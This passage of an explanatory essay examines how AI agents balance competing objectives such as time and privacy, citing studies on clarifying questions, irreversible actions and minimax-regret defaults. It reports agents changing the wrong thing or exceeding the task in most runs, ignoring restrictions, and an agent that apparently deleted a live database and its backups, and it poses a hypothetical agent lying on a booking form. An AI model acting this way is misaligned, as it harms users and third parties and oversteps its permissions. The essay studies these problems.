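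People seem to use their judgment when they have less to review. When Claude Code presents a plan for the whole job, users reject it 39 per cent of the time.

### How often agents ask

An agent could also pick out the important questions itself. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models from late 2025 office tasks with some information missing and a tool for asking the user. Over 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

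In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a larger scale. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with a goal, some context or a restriction left vague or missing. They ran each version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses (the software that feeds a model information and carries out its commands), for 20,160 runs in total. Agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6 per cent with the fourth. How often a user gets to decide therefore depends partly on the harness, which she may never have thought about.

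Agents that act without asking often guess wrong. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,208 instructions for 69 routine operations, such as deleting old files, and switched off all requests for confirmation. In the runs where an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or went further than the task required 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the time, depending on the agent and model.

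Asking can help a great deal. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 programming tasks from real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. They told the agents to question a simulated client before starting and then to work alone. They also tested two of the models without any questions and, separately, with the complete requirements from the start. The table shows the share of tasks for which the solution passed every test.

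| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions before starting | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

The simulated client knew every requirement, never got tired, and had a second program checking its replies, so real clients would do worse. But real clients usually know what the software should do, whereas an owner who can't rank A and D may have no settled answer for the agent to find.

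### Something no objective measures

Suppose a clinic's booking form asks whether the matter is urgent. Always answering "yes" gets earlier appointments and saves the owner an extra hour a month, so a version of B that lies is worth (9, 5) and the honest version is worth (8, 5). If the designers trained the agent on such forms without making honesty an objective, the honest version is missing from the set, as E was when nobody scored accuracy. If they didn't train it on such forms, the agent has no trained behaviour for them. Either way, the agent has to answer now, and computing a new set would take far too long.

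Huang and colleagues measured something similar when they blurred or removed the restrictions on what an agent was allowed to do. The share of runs in which the agents finished the work fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share that respected the restrictions fell by 73 points. Huang and colleagues also estimated that most of the violations would have remained even if every question the agents asked had received a full answer, presumably because an agent that doesn't know about a rule has no reason to ask about it.

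Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) state in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that, to serve a varied group of people, the objectives must include everything that any of them considers relevant. They also point out that most methods are efficient only with two to four objectives, while Shalom Schwartz's well-known psychological theory lists ten basic human values.

Designers can add objectives later, but not instantly. Korecki and colleagues' controller has a separate network for each objective, so a new objective requires one new network and leaves the others unchanged. A preference-conditioned network has one weight input per objective, so it has no input for a new objective's weight. Even for existing objectives, further training on new weights doesn't always help. When Yang and colleagues trained FP2 for 1,000 more steps on weights missing from its earlier training, its hypervolume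 rose on five simulated robots and fell on the sixth.

### Steps that cannot be undone

Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. An AI agent was reportedly working on a task in a test copy of the system when it deleted the company's live database and its backups. Choosing different weights afterward could not have repaired the damage.

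Most irreversible steps are less dramatic, such as when the errand agent opens accounts and can no longer reach D. Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly such commitments build up. They removed one piece of information from each task and supplied it partway through. They chose when to supply it based on how many actions the agent needed with full instructions. The table gives the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeded on tasks that use online tools.

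| When the information arrived | What the result should be | Which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the task | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

A missing goal has to arrive almost immediately. After 10 per cent of the task, supplying it nearly doubles the success rate, and after 70 per cent it makes no difference. Their explanation is that the value of an answer at time t is limited by how much of the work so far depended on it:

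value(t) ≤ value(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the share of actions up to t that relied on the missing information. A goal affects nearly every step, whereas an agent can often work out which data to use. The samples were small, with 5 to 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information. Late information can still help. On programming tasks, supplying a missing restriction after 90 per cent of the work raised the success rate from 0.56 to 0.68.

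The weight on hours is more like a goal than a data source, since it affects most of what the errand agent does. If the pattern holds for values, the owner's choice is worth most early on, when she has seen the least. In the 300 office sessions, GPT-5.2 did not ask its first question until 43 per cent of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not ask until halfway.

### Choosing before the task starts

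If the owner picks a complete policy in advance, the agent never has to wait for her, and she makes one decision instead of thousands. Research on when agents should ask questions supports this. *SWE-Clar* has the agent ask all its questions first. In the freelance conversations behind their tasks, Li and colleagues found that real clients revealed an average of 69 per cent of the requirements they had initially left out within the first quarter of the conversation. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that agents operating a computer succeed more consistently when somebody makes the instructions explicit before the run.

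This remedy settles the values at the start rather than keeping them open for longer. Its main advantage over a default is that the owner makes the choice. But when she picks B, she accepts every small trade-off inside it, including many she has never imagined. A passenger who chooses "comfortable" on a settings screen, for example, has in effect also chosen how the car behaves around motorcyclists. The policy she picks also doesn't address the clinic's question about urgency unless the designers thought of it.

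The agent may also misunderstand her. Even after the simulated clients fully explained a requirement, the agents described it wrongly in 2.8 to 6.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

### Weights that change during the run

*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels et al., 2019) studies tasks where the importance of each objective changes while the agent is working. The method trains a preference-conditioned network on a deliberately varied store of past experience, so that the network doesn't forget how to act when old weights return. This lets an agent follow new weights at once, but someone or something has to supply them. Market prices supply them for a mining company, but the errand owner's privacy has no market price.

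Harland and colleagues suggest reading the weights from the user's reactions. The agent follows its default, watches the user's face or listens to her tone, works out which objective displeased her, and moves to a different policy. They haven't tested the system. One version changes the estimated preference for each objective by

Δᵢ = αᵢ ζ (observedᵢ − idealᵢ) − τᵢ

where ζ is the strength of the reaction. The designers must choose an ideal result for each objective, a scale αᵢ and a threshold τᵢ below which the system ignores the reaction. So the designers no longer set the weights directly, but they decide what a frown means.

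The corrections also come late. Suppose the errand agent starts with a weight of 0.8 on hours, the owner's real weight is 0.3, and the agent lowers its weight by 0.1 after each month that displeases her. It follows A in the first month, B for the next four, and D from the sixth month. By her own weights, she loses 4 points in the first month and 1.1 in each of the next four, or 8.4 in total. Switching to D also doesn't retrieve her file from the shops that received it in the first month. Harland and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that such systems should offer explanations and make amends.

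### Asking only when it matters

A system could save the owner's attention for choices with a lot at stake. The usual way to measure this is to compare what she would get if the agent knew her weights with what she would get from the best single guess:

value of asking = E[ max over π of w·V(π) ] − max over π of E[ w·V(π) ]

If every weight on hours from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the first term for the errand agent is 7.75, the expected utility of the full set from the fourth section. Without asking, the agent's best choice is B, which averages 6.5. Asking therefore gains 1.25 points, and the agent should ask if interrupting her would lower her utility by less than that.

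The calculation needs three things she hasn't supplied: the range of weights she might have, a common scale for hours and privacy, and the burden of interrupting her, measured on that scale. If the designers assume a range in which hours carry at least half the weight, the value of asking falls to 0.32, and an agent that doesn't ask gives her A. Without a common scale, a difference of 1.25 between two policies has no meaning. A simpler rule, such as asking whenever two options differ by more than 3 on any objective, avoids the averaging but still treats 3 hours and 3 points of privacy as equally important.

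Developers are getting better at teaching agents when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) trains an agent according to the value of its questions. The agent asked a question in response to 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, and it judged correctly whether to ask in about 84 per cent of all cases, vague and clear. But *Asking What Matters* (2026) finds that performance on programming tasks often levels off or falls as an agent asks more, because some answers only add irrelevant material. *LHAW* (2026) accordingly measures the improvement per question as well as how often agents ask.

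All three measure a question's value by whether it helps the agent finish the task, so a question about privacy has no value when the form goes through either way.

### Reversible steps first

The agent could start with steps it can undo and leave the others until the owner has answered. The errand agent would shop as a guest at first, since it can open accounts later but can't take back the owner's details once a shop has them.

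This protects an owner who turns out to want D, but an owner who wants B, which saves her 8 hours a month, loses about 2 hours in a week of waiting. She can't get those hours back either. Calling the guest option reversible means treating lost privacy as permanent and lost time as recoverable, and whoever writes the rule makes that judgment.

Instructions alone may not be enough to make agents careful. Ji and colleagues wrote half of their instructions so that a mistake would affect a shared or live system and be hard to undo. The agents were almost as willing to act on these as on the instructions where a mistake would have small consequences.

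In the mode that replaces permission requests, Anthropic uses a second program, outside the model, to check each action and block those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It is never supposed to approve some actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside address, and a user who wants them has to leave the mode or run the command herself. For this kind of harm, the designers have adopted a lexical ranking like the one Benavoli and colleagues recommend for shutdown. Most users would probably accept this ranking, but the designers chose it before anyone used the system.

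### The default with the smallest regret

If the agent needs a default anyway, we can at least look for one that is never very bad. The regret of a policy under some weights is the best available score minus the score of that policy. The minimax-regret policy has the smallest worst-case regret:

choose π to minimise ( max over w of [ max over π′ of w·V(π′) − w·V(π) ] )

Whichever policy the errand agent follows, its score falls furthest below the best available score at one of the two extremes of the weight on hours, because the best available score is a convex function of that weight and each policy's score is linear.

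| Policy | Regret if only privacy counts | Regret if only hours count | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| E | 6 | 8 | 8 |

B is the minimax-regret policy over all weighted sums. An owner who scores outcomes with a weighted sum loses at most 5 points when the agent follows B instead of the best policy for those weights. If the agent can randomize, following B with probability 10/13 and D otherwise lowers the worst regret to about 3.85.

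Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier applied this rule to sequential tasks in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs using Nondominated Policies* (2010), where designers know only that the rewards lie within certain limits. They first find the policies that are best for at least one possible reward, much as a convex coverage set does for weights, and then use them to compute the minimax-regret policy. They found that a small part of that set was often enough for a close approximation, and that using it made the calculation much faster. A designer who has already computed a coverage set can therefore get this default with little extra work.

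The rule doesn't need a guess about which weights are likely, so it is easier to defend than a default weight of one half. But it compares hours with points of privacy, so its answer depends on the units. If we measure time in minutes, A's worst regret is still 10, while B's rises to 120, and the rule now chooses A. The answer also depends on which other policies are available. If the designers add one that saves 20 hours and keeps no privacy, its worst regret is 10 and B's is now 12, so the new policy becomes the default and an owner who has said nothing loses all her privacy.
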